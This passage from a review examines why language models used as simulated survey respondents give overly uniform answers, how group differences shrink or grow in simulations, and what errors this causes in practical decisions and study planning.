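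Li and colleagues have indirect evidence that models favour common answers. On abortion, GPT-4's answers matched real people's 49 percent of the time, weighted by population. Drawing answers in each subgroup's true proportions would have matched 44 percent of the time, and always giving the subgroup's most common answer would have matched 56 percent. On immigration, the three figures were 55, 45 and 59 percent. GPT-4 matched more people than proportional sampling would have, but these figures don't show why it answered that way.

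Li and colleagues also tried combining narrower prompts. For example, they asked GPT-4 what men of each combination of race, education and religion think about abortion, rather than what a man thinks, then weighted the answers by each subgroup's share of the population. On abortion, this gave much more varied answers than the direct question. It helped less on immigration, because GPT-4 gave the same answer for nearly every subgroup. They conclude that biased knowledge cannot be the whole explanation, since the model can produce other answers when the prompt calls for them.

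The method restores differences only between the narrower subgroups, and the answers within each one may still be identical. It also made the abortion answers worse, with accuracy for women falling from about 0.5 to about 0.35 when the researchers combined the most detailed personas. A model that stereotyped every religion would produce the same rise in variety, so the test is weak evidence for the hypothesis.

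Ziaei tested this more directly by training a small model, Qwen 3.5 9B, with a reward for each answer equal to the share of real people in that country who had given it. The expected reward is therefore Li and colleagues' U. Training lowered the SD ratio from 0.73 to 0.21 and raised exact matches with real respondents from 38 to 48 percent. This shows, for one model, that rewarding common answers causes spread to shrink. A second version rewarded matches with each individual's own answer, which also favours common answers, but its SD ratio fell only to 0.70. Ziaei suggests that individual answers are too random to give the training a steady direction.

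### Training after the first stage

A base model has been through only the first stage of training. Developers usually then train it on examples of good replies (instruction tuning), and after that on judgements about which of two replies is better (preference training). If these later stages cause the uniformity, base models should give varied answers and their tuned versions should not.

In *Diminished Diversity-of-Thought in a Standard Large Language Model*, Park, Schoenegger and Zhu (2023) tried to repeat 14 psychology studies with text-davinci-003, a tuned OpenAI model. They could not analyse six of them because the model gave the same or almost the same answer in run after run to questions on which people differ. They called this the "correct answer" effect, since the model responded as if only one answer were right. Most of these answers stayed the same when the options were reordered.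 *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a review of preference training with human raters, cites Kirk and colleagues on the difficulty of getting diverse responses from models trained this way. It adds that base models' probabilities are often well calibrated, and that preference training can skew them towards the likelier answers.

Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, set out the mathematics behind this. Preference training usually maximises a reward while penalising the model for moving away from its starting point. The best solution is:

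new probability ∝ old probability × exp(β × reward)

A larger β means a weaker penalty. Suppose two answers start out equally likely and raters like one slightly more, which gives it a reward 0.1 higher. Its probability rises to 73 percent with β at 10 and to 99.3 percent with β at 50. A slight preference among raters can therefore lead the model to give one answer almost every time.

*One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, by Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2024), compared five pairs of small open models that differed mainly in preference training. In one task, 150 simulated people each named a colour for each of 199 words, twice. If one person's two answers differ as much as two people's answers do, the population amounts to one person with some noise. Humans scored 15.82 on a measure of how far a population is from this, and no model came close. Preference training lowered the score by only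 about 0.5 points, so the models without it, most of which had already had instruction tuning, were also far too uniform. In a second task, about which animals or politicians resemble each other, preference training again reduced variety in most pairs, though not in the Gemma pair. Adding unrelated or scrambled sentences to the prompt increased variety more than adding a persona did.

*SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) compared 13 base models with their tuned versions on questions from 20 data sets. A score of 100 means a model matches the human distribution perfectly, and 0 means it does no better than giving every option the same probability. On questions where people largely agreed, tuning raised the score by up to 40 points. The benefit shrank steadily as people disagreed more and disappeared at about 80 percent of the maximum entropy, which for a yes/no question is a split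 of roughly 76 to 24. On questions that divided people more evenly, tuning lowered the score.

Part of this pattern arises automatically, because a model that spreads its probabilities widely will do well when people are divided and badly when they agree, even if it contains no information about them. Hu and colleagues also read the base models' probabilities directly but asked the tuned models to state percentages, because the tuned models' own probabilities gave far worse scores. Tuning was therefore not the only difference between the base and tuned results.

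They then split the average effect of tuning into a loss of 1.74 points from less varied predictions and a gain of 6.46 points from everything else, such as better instruction-following. They call the analysis causal, but it is a regression on observed scores, and nobody changed the variety of the predictions independently, so the two figures are best read as correlations.

### Base and tuned models in 2026

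Ziaei followed one model through its whole training. The Tulu 3 developers started from Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and released a copy after each stage. Ziaei gave every copy the same 10,000 pairs of persona and question, covering 12 countries and six questions, and compared the SD with the human one inside each country:

| Stage | SD ratio | Exact matches |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1.22 | 50.3% |
| After instruction tuning | 0.59 | 51.2% |
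| After preference training | 0.64 | 49.7% |
| After reinforcement learning on checkable tasks | 0.60 | 50.6% |

Half of the spread disappeared during instruction tuning, with almost no gain in accuracy, and preference training restored a little of it. This is consistent with the small effect Murthy and colleagues found, and suggests that critics have blamed preference training too much. It is the clearest evidence so far about when the loss happens, although it covers only one family of models.

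The first step in the table is the least certain. The base model continued plain text, whereas the tuned copies received a chat prompt, which could explain some of the drop. The base model was also too varied, and its answers were further from real people's on average (1.12 scale points, against 0.93 after instruction tuning), so some of its extra spread is probably noise.

Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Emulate or Estimate?*, tested three pairs of base and tuned models on 59 Pew questions about the economy. The models either answered in their own words as individual members of a group, with another model sorting the replies into the survey's options, or stated what percentage of the group would choose each option. The table gives the average distance from the human distribution, where lower is better:

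| | Answering as individuals | Stating percentages |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B, base | 0.457 | 0.492 |
| Qwen3 14B, tuned | 0.703 | 0.422 |
| Olmo 3 7B, base | 0.415 | 0.605 |
| Olmo 3 7B, tuned | 0.573 | 0.603 |
| Olmo 3 32B, base | 0.443 | 0.460 |
| Olmo 3 32B, tuned | 0.643 | 0.347 |
| Equal percentages for every option | 0.582 | 0.582 |

When the models answered as individual members of a group, the base model was closer to real people than the tuned model in all three pairs, and two of the tuned models did worse than a baseline that gave every answer an equal percentage. When the models instead stated the group's percentages, the tuned models did as well or better. Tuning therefore kept the information about a group's range of opinion, but the tuned models no longer produced that range when they played its members. The distance between the models' answers and real people's combines errors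 in the average with errors in the spread, so it can't show lost variety on its own. The wording of the replies does suggest lost variety, because the tuned models' texts resembled one another 8 to 14 times as much as the base models' did, even at a temperature of 1.5.

Grief-Albert and colleagues suggest that a tuned model simulates a helpful assistant who in turn simulates a Republican, so the same assistant character shapes every answer. They didn't test this idea, and they acknowledge the simpler possibility that tuning just makes the output less random.

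*The Alignment Tax* (2026) reports an even larger difference between the base and tuned versions of Qwen3 14B. When each model answered the same question ten times, the base model gave an average of 9.3 distinct answers and the tuned model gave 3.6. But these were factual questions, where agreement is often desirable, and the count depended on shared wording rather than shared opinion.

The best causal evidence comes from Dierking and colleagues, who trained three models on questions about everyday decisions with two reasonable answers, such as an individualist one and a collectivist one, to prefer one side. Early in the first pass through the data, instruction-style training made the models choose that side on nearly all new questions. With more training, they also became worse at giving the other side's answer when explicitly asked for it. Preference training had both effects too, and they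 carried over to topics left out of the training.

In most of these failures, the model could no longer identify which answer matched the requested view. Training it only to identify the right answer restored much of its ability to give that answer and left its default mostly unchanged. This matters for silicon samples because a persona is also a request to answer from a particular point of view. But the training was deliberately one-sided, unlike the training of commercial models. Dierking and colleagues also did not simulate respondents or measure an SD.

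Further training can also widen the spread of a model's answers. When Bafna and colleagues fine-tuned models on survey data from 2024 or 2025, the average variance for their Baltimore questions rose from 0.06 to 0.09, close to the human 0.10. The models' ranking of questions by variance also moved somewhat closer to the human ranking, with the correlation rising from 0.31 to 0.43 or 0.44, but the full distributions still differed from the human ones on almost every question. In SimBench, a Llama model that other researchers had trained on people's choices in psychology experiments improved most on questions where people disagree.

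Ziaei got the opposite result. Preference-style training on World Values Survey answers lowered the SD ratio of the Tulu model from 0.64 to 0.50, while exact matches rose to 57.9 percent. Ziaei's main results use temperature 0, so even a model that learned the full range of answers would look narrow. But at temperature 1 the ratio was still only 0.51, which means this model's probabilities had themselves narrowed. Ziaei did not repeat that check for the version trained on human answers by plain imitation, where the log score should preserve the range.

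### Unrepresentative training text

People who write a lot online are not a random sample of the population. Li and colleagues' biased sample hypothesis is that the training text over-represents some groups and opinions, so the model learns a distorted picture of opinion. If the hypothesis is right, base models should already have this distortion.

A slant in the text tends to shift the average more than the spread. Suppose 55 percent of a group agrees with a statement, but 70 percent of what its members write about it supports it. If agreement is scored as 1 and disagreement as 0, a model that reproduced the text exactly would raise the mean from 0.55 to 0.70 but lower the SD only from 0.50 to 0.46. To halve the SD, about 93 percent of the text would have to be on one side.

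The wide spread of the base model in Ziaei's study is also evidence against training text as the main cause of uniformity, as is Boelaert and colleagues' finding that models' errors don't resemble the views of any particular over-represented group. But training text probably does matter for opinions and experiences that people rarely write down. Murthy and colleagues noticed that models linked abstract words to a few stock colours, such as green for jealousy, while people's choices were more scattered. The simulated Koreans who could nearly always use a computer may be another example, since people who have never used one leave little trace online. None of these studies varied the training text, so the evidence is circumstantial.

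### Personas that leave things out

Two people can share an age, a party and a religion and still disagree because of experiences that no persona includes. Ziaei thinks this partly explains the lost spread and cites work by Joon Sung Park and colleagues, who built simulated people from two-hour interviews. The simulated people reproduced their real counterparts' answers 85 percent as accurately as those people reproduced their own when asked again. This figure measures accuracy rather than spread.

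A model can give varied answers even when a persona lacks detail. If a persona says only "you are a Republican" and 60 percent of Republicans agree with a statement, the model could agree in 60 percent of its answers. It would often be wrong about a particular Republican, but the subgroup's SD would be exactly right. GPT-5-mini doesn't seem to do this. In Suchecki and Florès's masking test, hiding facts from the persona hardly increased the variation that the persona did not explain.

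Ziaei's results also support this. In Nigeria, Ethiopia and Kenya, the fine-tuned Tulu model's answers varied less than the best single guess for each persona would have, so the model was failing to use differences that the personas contained. Several experiments have found that richer personas can still raise the SD. They compensate for the missing sampling, without restoring it, by giving the model more information that can change its answers.

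### How the explanations fit together

Missing detail and prediction together explain why models give the typical answer. A persona is consistent with a range of answers, and a model that gives its best guess reduces that range to one. The log score used in the first stage of training doesn't push the model towards a single best guess, but later training can, and the training text influences which answer the model gives. The main disagreement is over whether the model never had the variety or later training removed it, and comparisons of base and tuned models favour the second view.

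| Explanation | What researchers changed | What is still correlation or conjecture |
|---|---|---|
| Rewarding the likeliest answer | The reward, in one small model (Ziaei) | Whether commercial training contains a similar reward |
| Later training | The amount and direction of training (Dierking and colleagues) | How much each stage removes in most models; the split of gains and losses in SimBench; the assistant character |
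| Unrepresentative text | Nothing | The whole explanation |
| Missing detail | The facts in the persona (Suchecki and Florès, Qin and colleagues) | Whether enough detail would restore the full spread |

A cleaner test would be to give a base model and its tuned versions the same plain-text prompt at a temperature of 1, and report the SD ratio within ordinary social subgroups. Outside researchers can run this test only on open models, because the developers of the leading commercial models do not release the base versions.

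## Whether group differences shrink or grow, and which groups are flattened most

If a model gives everyone in a group that group's typical answer, the differences between groups can either grow or disappear. Take two yes/no questions on which real group A is 20 points more likely to agree than real group B, and a model that always gives each group's majority answer:

| | Group A agrees | Group B agrees | Gap |
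|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1, human | 60% | 40% | 20 points |
| Question 1, simulated | 100% | 0% | 100 points |
| Question 2, human | 80% | 60% | 20 points |
| Question 2, simulated | 100% | 100% | 0 points |

Every simulated group is unanimous on both questions, so no variety remains within any group. On the first question, the groups have different majority answers, and the model makes the groups give completely opposite answers. On the second, most people in both groups give the same answer, so the difference between the simulated groups disappears.

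These errors cause different harms. The first turns a modest tendency into a stereotype, in which nobody in group A disagrees and everybody in group B does. The second hides a group's views. Members of group B are twice as likely to disagree as members of group A (40 percent against 20), but the simulation shows no difference between them.

Real models rarely go this far. They can also get a group's typical answer wrong, which may reverse a difference between groups or invent one. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), an audit of simulated respondents, found that their answers varied too little and showed demographic effects that human data do not support.

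### Evidence that differences shrink

In Eriksson and colleagues' study of everyday norms, GPT-5's estimates varied about half as much between societies as the survey averages did. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave similar results, with SD ratios across societies between 0.43 and 0.47.

Sampling error could explain part of the shortfall, because it makes the surveyed societies look more different than they are. To remove it, Eriksson and colleagues split each society's respondents in half and calculated the covariance between the two sets of averages. Real differences between societies appear in both halves, but the sampling errors in the two halves are unrelated. After this correction, the models' SD was still 47 to 54 percent of the human SD.

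The models also ranked societies poorly. For a typical scenario, their estimates correlated with the survey averages at 0.23 to 0.33, though the correlation was higher for kissing and flirting. Prompting in local languages removed 22 to 69 percent of the shortfall in spread. But in a further test with four societies and their four languages, the added differences matched the real ones better in only two of the four models.

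*Necessary for What?* (Wang, Shan and Ku, 2026) studied individual respondents, using a Pew survey about economic inequality and the American questions on national identity from an international survey, with 2,513 respondents in total. Eleven open models received 15 demographic facts about each person and eight of that person's earlier answers, then gave a probability for each possible answer to another question.

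Wang and colleagues compared pairs of groups, such as Catholics and atheists, by the share of each group that chose one side of the answer scale. They kept the pairs that differed by at least 5 percentage points among real people, with a 95 percent interval that excluded zero. In both surveys, the median model's differences were about a fifth as large as those among real people (a ratio of 0.21).

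Choosing pairs with large human differences exaggerates the shrinkage somewhat, because some of those differences were large by chance. But for the same pairs, a conventional prediction program trained on other respondents' answers to the same questions produced differences 74 percent as large as the human ones on one survey and 55 percent as large on the other. The selection therefore cannot explain most of the shrinkage in the language models' results.

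In one example, the share of respondents who did not want the federal government to prioritize reducing economic inequality was 20 percentage points lower among Black respondents than among White respondents. Seven of the eleven models put the two groups within 5 points of each other, even though the prompt included each person's race. In another example, Catholics were 34 points more likely than atheists to say that the federal government is not responsible for providing an adequate income in retirement, but seven models predicted that atheists would be more likely to say this.

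The remaining group differences came mainly from the demographic labels in the prompt. Wang and colleagues tested this by combining each person's earlier answers with the demographic profile of a randomly chosen person. Among real people, those with incomes of at least $100,000 were 45 percentage points more likely to own stocks or similar investments outside retirement accounts than those earning $30,000 to $50,000. The median model's gap was 51 points when the researchers grouped its answers by the income in the prompt, but 2 points when they grouped them by the real income of the person who gave the earlier answers.

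### Evidence that differences grow

Smith found that synthetic respondents exaggerated demographic differences. These respondents were digital twins of Pew's own survey panelists, and the model received each panelist's demographic profile and earlier answers. Wang and colleagues used much the same design and found that the differences shrank, so including earlier answers in the prompt does not explain the disagreement.

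*When Synthetic Users Fail* found that models exaggerated group differences even more. It tested Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two Llama models on ten questions from the General Social Survey and 16 from the World Values Survey. The personas contained only demographic facts, which in the American survey included political views and party. For each question and attribute, the paper measured the gap between the group most likely to choose the high end of the scale and the group least likely to. Sonnet's median gap was 2.3 times the human gap on the American survey and 2.5 times on the international one.

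Chance could produce much of this. The human gaps come from the full surveys, while the simulated gaps come from about 100 people per question, or about 14 in each of the seven political categories. If everyone had a 50 percent chance of choosing the high end, regardless of politics, the highest and lowest categories would still differ by about 36 percentage points on average. Chance produces smaller gaps when simulated people answer nearly alike, but it still makes the twofold figure unreliable. The problem is worse for countries, because the international sample had fewer than two people per country for each question.

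The paper's other measure is stronger evidence. It calculates the share of all the variance in answers that lies between groups:

η² = between-group variance / (between-group variance + within-group variance)

Political views explained about 10 percent of the real variance in attitudes to gender roles, but between 60 and 69 percent of the simulated variance. For confidence in banks, they explained about 1.5 percent of the real variance and up to 67 percent of the simulated variance. Small samples also inflate η², the share of variance explained, by about 6 percentage points with seven categories and 100 people. That could account for much of the median excess on the American survey, which was between 3 and 10 points, but not for the political results.

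The over-determination in Suchecki and Florès's European data is also evidence that models exaggerate group differences, and with 14,000 personas, it is unlikely to be due to chance. However, those personas included personal values as well as demographic facts.

Ratto covered seven areas, from health and crime to technology use, and found that models compressed group differences on some topics and exaggerated them on others. On specific questions, the models erased group differences in access to services and other parts of people's experience, but exaggerated differences by education, sex and race. They also rarely got right which groups differ most.

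Giving every group the survey's average answer would have been more accurate overall than using the models' answers for each group, even though it would have erased all differences between groups.

### The homogenisation rate

In *Alignment by Stereotyping*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) provide the clearest evidence that groups can lose variety whether the differences between them shrink or grow. They gave seven models the demographic profiles of 1,000 people from the World Values Survey and asked each model 55 questions per person. They then measured how much the simulated members of a group varied, how far apart the groups were, and how often the model moved a person towards the middle of that person's group.

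The last measure is the homogenisation rate. It treats a person's 55 answers as one point and the group's median answers as another, the centre. A person counts towards the rate if the simulated answers are closer to the centre than the real ones:

distance(simulated answers, centre) < distance(real answers, centre)

Suppose there are two questions and the centre is 3 on both. Someone who answers 1 and 5 is √8 ≈ 2.83 from the centre. If the model answers 2 and 4 for that person, its answers are √2 ≈ 1.41 from the centre, so the person counts.

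The human baseline is about 50 percent. If another real member of the group answered in the person's place, that member would be closer to the centre about half the time. The results were:

| Model | SD ratio within groups | Distance between groups, simulated / human | Homogenisation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.58 | 0.52 | 28% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.75 | 1.03 | 55% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.49 | 1.40 | 69% |
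| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.57 | 1.46 | 83% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.57 | 1.40 | 80% |
| QwQ-32B | 1.04 | 1.77 | 67% |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.55 | 0.95 | 81% |

Zhong and colleagues call the first measure a variance ratio, but their formula divides one SD by another. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-72B have almost the same SD ratio, so they lost about the same amount of variety within groups. But Llama-3.1-8B roughly halved the distance between groups, while Qwen2.5-72B increased it by almost half.

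Five models pulled people towards their own group in particular, rather than only towards a general average. Zhong and colleagues tested this by shuffling the group labels 10,000 times and recalculating the homogenisation rate each time. For these five models, the rate was significantly higher with the true labels than with shuffled ones on all six attributes, which included age, education and occupation. Their rates ran from 55 to 83 percent.

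However, the rate mixes errors in the average with errors in the spread. If every simulated person answers 5 and 5 in the two-question example, their SD is 0, but they are all 2.83 from the centre. Most real members are probably closer than that, so the rate would be low. A similar effect may explain why Llama-3.1-8B has an SD ratio of 0.58 but a rate of only 28 percent.

The same weakness affects the paper's most hopeful result. Zhong and colleagues replaced the profile with a conversation about careers or investments in which the same facts came up gradually. The average homogenisation rate fell from 66 to 44 percent, which they interpret as a partial reversal of stereotyping. The conversations did weaken stereotypes, and the distance between groups shrank in all seven models. But in six of the seven, the SD ratio also fell, meaning that the members of each group became more alike. For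 Qwen2.5-72B, it fell from 0.57 to 0.38. GPT-5.1 was the exception, with an SD ratio that rose from 0.55 to 0.69.

### Topic, model or measure

With the same people and questions, Zhong and colleagues found ratios from 0.52 to 1.77 depending on the model. Model size may be part of the reason. In both the Llama and Qwen families, the larger model put the groups further apart. Wang and colleagues also found that larger models reproduced between 6 and 18 percentage points more of the real differences on the Pew survey. A larger model may respond more strongly to the labels in a prompt, which helps when group differences are too small but further exaggerates those that are already too large.

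But the choice of model cannot fully explain whether group differences shrink or grow, because Llama-3.1-8B shrank them in Zhong and colleagues' study and enlarged them in *When Synthetic Users Fail*.

Some of the disagreement comes from the measures. η², the share of total variance that lies between groups, can rise even when groups move closer together, because it also depends on the variance within them. Suppose that among real people the between-group variance is 0.10 and the within-group variance is 0.90, so η² is 10 percent. If a simulation halves the between-group variance to 0.05 and cuts the within-group variance to 0.15, η² rises to 0.05 / 0.20 = 25 percent. A researcher using η² could correctly report that demographics explain far too much of the variance, while another using between-group variance could correctly report that group differences have shrunk.

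The choice of which gaps to compare also affects whether they appear to shrink or grow. Wang and colleagues began with differences that were large among humans, which makes shrinkage more likely. Growth is more likely in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, which took the largest simulated gap from a small sample. Neither choice fully explains the results, but together they make the two papers look more contradictory than they are.

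Topic explains a good part of the rest. When Wang and colleagues divided the Pew questions by wording, the median model reproduced 76 percent of group differences in people's circumstances, such as debts and savings, but only 22 percent of those in attitudes. Among differences of 20 points or more, the figures were 92 percent and 34 percent.

That division does not fit every study. Ratto found that models erased differences in some of people's circumstances, and the largest exaggerations in *When Synthetic Users Fail* were in attitudes. A better predictor may be how familiar the link is between the label and the answer. Most people could guess that richer people own more stocks, and a great deal of text connects political views with gender roles. Far less text connects religion with retirement policy, or a particular society with reading a newspaper in public. Eriksson and colleagues suggest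 a similar explanation for their results, which is that people may discuss cultural differences over kissing and flirting more openly than differences over ordinary behaviour. Nobody has tested this explanation across the conflicting studies, and it would still have to account for why the models exaggerated a very small political difference in confidence in banks.

### Which groups lose the most variety

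People tend to see members of other groups as more alike than members of their own, which psychologists call the out-group homogeneity effect. Language models learn partly from what outsiders write about a group, so they could pick up the same tendency, especially for groups that write less of the training text.

In 2024, Messi Lee and colleagues had ChatGPT write short texts about Americans of different races and genders, then used embeddings to measure how similar the texts about each group were to one another. Texts about Black, Asian and Hispanic Americans resembled one another more than texts about White Americans did, and texts about women were slightly more alike than texts about men. In later tests with GPT-4, Lee found the same pattern at most temperature settings, so adding randomness did not reliably remove it.

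In 2025, Angelina Wang, Jamie Morgenstern and John Dickerson distinguished two ways a model can misrepresent a group. Misportrayal means its answers are closer to what outsiders imagine members would say than to what members do say. Flattening means its answers vary less than the members' own. They found both when they compared four models with 3,200 people. Wang, Shan and Ku instead use "flattening" to mean that differences between groups shrink towards zero.

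Variety in written text can differ from variety in survey answers. Ten simulated women could give ten different reasons for choosing 4 on a five-point scale, so their texts would vary while the SD of their answers would be zero. Ten others could mention the same experiences in nearly the same words and still choose different numbers. Lee and colleagues also compared texts about one group with texts about another, without a human benchmark for either. If real people from one group write about more similar subjects than people from the other, some of the difference between the simulated texts would be accurate.

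Most survey evidence about particular groups concerns accuracy rather than spread. Ratto found lower accuracy for people with less education, lower incomes or no work, and for racial and ethnic minorities. Smith found especially large errors for Black adults and for Republicans, who are not a small or poorly documented group. In the international norms study, Eriksson and colleagues found larger errors for less developed societies, but most of that pattern, and in some models all of it, disappeared once they accounted for how unusual a society's norms were and how much its ratings varied between scenarios.

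Wang and colleagues give the most detail on which differences disappear. Income differences kept 71 percent of their human size on the Pew survey, while religious differences in attitudes had a median ratio of 0.00. On the international survey, differences by ethnic origin had a median ratio of 0.01, and when the models did produce a clear difference, it was in the wrong direction almost half the time. For example, six of the eleven models made people of Mexican origin less likely than people of English origin to consider American ancestry important for being truly American, the opposite of the pattern among real respondents. These results mean that the models lost the differences between religious and ethnic groups, which is separate from losing the disagreement within each group.

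Disadvantaged groups do not always vary more in reality than in simulation. The oldest and least educated people in Song and Hong's Korean survey were nearly unanimous about the computer tasks, so there was little disagreement for the simulation to remove.

### A fair comparison between a minority and a majority

A minority can have a lower SD ratio than a majority even when the model flattens both equally. The simplest reason is a small human sample. Suppose the true ratio is 0.65 for every group. With 20 real members and roughly bell-shaped answers, the standard error of the log ratio is at least √(1/38) = 0.16, so the measured ratio will usually fall between 0.47 and 0.89. If a survey contains ten groups of that size, the lowest ratio will be around 0.51. An analyst looking for the "most flattened" group will therefore tend to pick a small one.

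Small samples also inflate the measured errors in group averages. FlowingData's *Real polling asks real people unlike synthetic sampling* (2025) quotes Morris's comparison for Verasight, in which the average error was about 8 points for the main subgroups but reached 15 points for Black respondents on disapproval of Donald Trump, and 30 points for a smaller group. Verasight's *Synthetic Sampling Report IV* used 2,000 interviews. In a sample of that size, a group that makes up 1 percent of the population has about 20 members. A percentage near 50 within that group has a margin of error of 22 points, so even a perfect simulation would often appear to be 10 points off.

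A different average can also lower the ratio, because answers on a rating scale have less room to vary near the ends. Suppose the model moves both groups to the same high average on a five-point scale:

| | Minority | Majority |
|---|---|---|
| Human mean | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| Human SD | 1.20 | 1.04 |
| Simulated mean | 4.3 | 4.3 |
| Simulated SD | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| SD ratio | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| Human SD as a share of the largest possible | 60% | 60% |
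| Simulated SD as a share of the largest possible | 50% | 50% |

The minority has lost more of its spread, but the extra loss comes from the larger error in its average. Both groups have lost the same amount relative to the spread their averages allow.

A fair comparison would use the same questions for both groups, personas with the same amount of detail, and one draw per persona. The analyst would repeatedly take random samples of the majority, each as small as the minority sample, and calculate the SD ratio for each. If the minority's ratio is lower than nearly all of these, its small sample size is unlikely to explain the difference. Reporting the error in each group's average and the relative variability index would help show whether the difference comes from the ends of the scale.

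The test should use the difference between the two log ratios, with its own interval. With 50 real minority members, 1,000 real majority members and 500 simulated people in each group, the minority's ratio would have to be about 20 percent lower than the majority's (0.52 against 0.65, for example) for the difference to be significant on a single question. With 200 real minority members, 13 percent would be enough. Combining many questions makes the test more sensitive, but the gain is smaller than it would be with independent answers, because the same few people answer every question.

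## What goes wrong when uniform segments are used for decisions

Lost variety does the most damage when a decision depends on people far from their group's average. Suppose the members of a segment rate a new product from 0 to 100, with a mean of 50 and an SD of 25, and the company counts anyone above 80 as an enthusiast. If the ratings roughly follow a bell curve, 80 is 1.2 SDs above the mean and about 11.5 percent of people are above it. Suppose a language model simulates the segment with the right mean but an SD of 12.5. The cut-off is then 2.4 SDs above the mean, and only 0.8 percent of the simulated people are above it. In a segment of 100,000, the company would expect about 800 enthusiasts when there are actually about 11,500.

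Halving the SD has removed 93 percent of the enthusiasts, and a check of the average would find nothing wrong. The size and direction of the error depend on the cut-off:

| Rating above | Real people (SD 25) | Simulated people (SD 12.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 78.8% | 94.5% |
| 50 | 50% | 50% |
| 60 | 34.5% | 21.2% |
| 80 | 11.5% | 0.8% |

The simulation also underrepresents people who dislike the product. Only 5.5 percent of simulated people rate it 30 or lower, compared with 21.2 percent of real people.

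A decision is safe from this problem when it depends only on the average. A shop that wants to know how much coffee its customers will buy in total needs only the average per customer and the number of customers, so a simulation with the right average and no spread would lead it to order the right amount. The shop would go wrong if it used the same simulation to estimate how many customers would buy a bulk pack.

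### Dissenters within a minority

A city council might want to know what members of an ethnic minority think of a plan to merge two schools. Suppose their support averages 65 out of 100, again with an SD of 25. About 27 percent lean against the plan, with scores below 50, and 11.5 percent strongly oppose it, with scores below 35. In a simulation with half the SD, these shares fall to 11.5 and 0.8 percent. The council would conclude that nearly nine in ten members of the group support the plan and almost none strongly oppose it.

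If the council simulated 100 members of the group, there would be a 44 percent chance that none was strongly opposed. Simulating 5,000 would produce about 40 strong opponents, but their share would still be far too low. A human survey of 1,000 residents would include only 50 members of the group, because the group makes up 5 percent of the city. But about six of those 50 would be strongly opposed, and the council could ask them why.

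Verasight, which sells human surveys and so has a stake in the comparison, found a similar real case. Morris reported that 70 percent of Black respondents in its June 2025 survey disapproved of Donald Trump's performance as president, compared with 85 percent of their simulated counterparts. The simulation therefore halved the share who did not disapprove, from 30 percent to 15 percent.

These errors, though, are in shares rather than spread. In the "other race" category, 60 percent of real respondents and 40 percent of simulated ones disapproved, a 20-point error that leaves the SD unchanged. The average error across subgroups was 8 points.

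In *Can Large Language Models Replicate Survey Data Across Topics?*, Morris and Leff (2026) compared GPT-5.2 with 2,000 American adults on a wider range of subjects and found larger errors. Across 52 questions with a single answer, the simulated shares for the whole sample were off by 14.5 points on average. The error was 12.1 points for politics and 23.4 for health care, where people's experiences have less to do with their demographics.

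Morris and Leff left questions that allowed several answers out of the main analysis because the model did so badly on them. The model never chose 24 of the 77 options, including one that 40 percent of the real respondents had ticked. A company that asked a model which features its customers want could wrongly conclude that nobody wants some popular ones.

### A study with too few people

Researchers use the SD to decide how many people a study needs, so a simulated SD that is too small leads them to recruit too few. Bisbee and colleagues worked out an example from their comparison of GPT-3.5 with American voters. In it, a researcher wants to test whether partisans' preference for their own party has grown since 2012, when they rated it 47.4 points warmer than the other party on average. The researcher wants 99 percent power, meaning a 99 percent chance of detecting the change if it is real.

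At the usual 5 percent significance level, a standard approximation for the number of people is:

n ≈ (4.29 × SD / effect)² + 2

In the human data, the gap had grown by 7.8 points and its SD was 31.4. In the simulated data, it had grown by 12.5 points and its SD was 16.1. Mixing the figures separates the two errors:

| Effect | SD | People needed |
|---|---|---|
| Human (7.8) | Human (31.4) | 300 |
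| Human (7.8) | Simulated (16.1) | 81 |
| Simulated (12.5) | Human (31.4) | 118 |
| Simulated (12.5) | Simulated (16.1) | 33 |

The smaller SD cuts the planned sample by a factor of (31.4/16.1)² = 3.8, and the exaggerated effect cuts it by a further factor of (12.5/7.8)² = 2.6, so the study would be about a tenth of the size it should be. With 33 real people, the chance of detecting the true change would be a little under 30 percent. The researcher would probably miss it and might conclude that the parties' supporters had not moved apart.

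The figures come from an old model, but the rule applies to any simulation. If the SD ratio is 0.65 and the effect is right, the planned sample is too small by a factor of 1/0.65², or about 2.4. A pilot survey of 50 real people would be safer and, with roughly bell-shaped answers, would usually put the required sample in this example between 200 and 450.

### The value of a simulated answer in real interviews

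Bang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?*, measured simulated answers in units of real people. A model that predicts the share choosing each option is worth r respondents if its average squared error equals that of a random sample of r people:

r = V / G

V is the average over questions of Σθₖ(1 − θₖ), where θₖ is the real share of people who choose option k. G is the model's squared error, summed over the options and averaged over questions. On yes/no questions that split 60–40, V is 0.48. A model that misses each share by 10 points has a G of 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02, so it is about as accurate as a random sample of V/G = 24 people.

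The formula also applies to a model that gives every member of a group the majority answer. On questions that split 60–40, G is 0.16 + 0.16 = 0.32, and the model is equivalent to a sample of 1.5 people, however many respondents it simulates. On questions that split 90–10, it is equivalent to nine people. Uniform answers therefore do the least harm where the group hardly disagrees.

Bang and colleagues mostly avoided this problem by asking models to state percentages instead of playing individuals. For subgroups, they used 246 questions from weekly American polls in October and early November 2026, after the models' training had ended. They predicted the answers of 20 groups, defined by characteristics such as age, ideology and party. Claude Fable 5.2, from Anthropic, did best:

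| Prediction for a subgroup | Worth in members of that group |
|---|---|
| The survey's overall result, used for every group | 15 |
| The model alone | 27 |
| The overall result plus the gap that the model predicts | 116 |
| The model with the overall result in its prompt | 163 |

On a question that splits 60–40, a sample of 27 people has a typical error of about 9 points, and a sample of 163 has a typical error of about 4. The gain is large because a model tends to make the same mistake about a group as about the whole population. Suppose it predicts 60 percent support overall and 70 percent among the young, but real overall support is 50 percent. Adding the predicted 10-point gap to the real figure gives 60 percent for the young, which removes the shared error.

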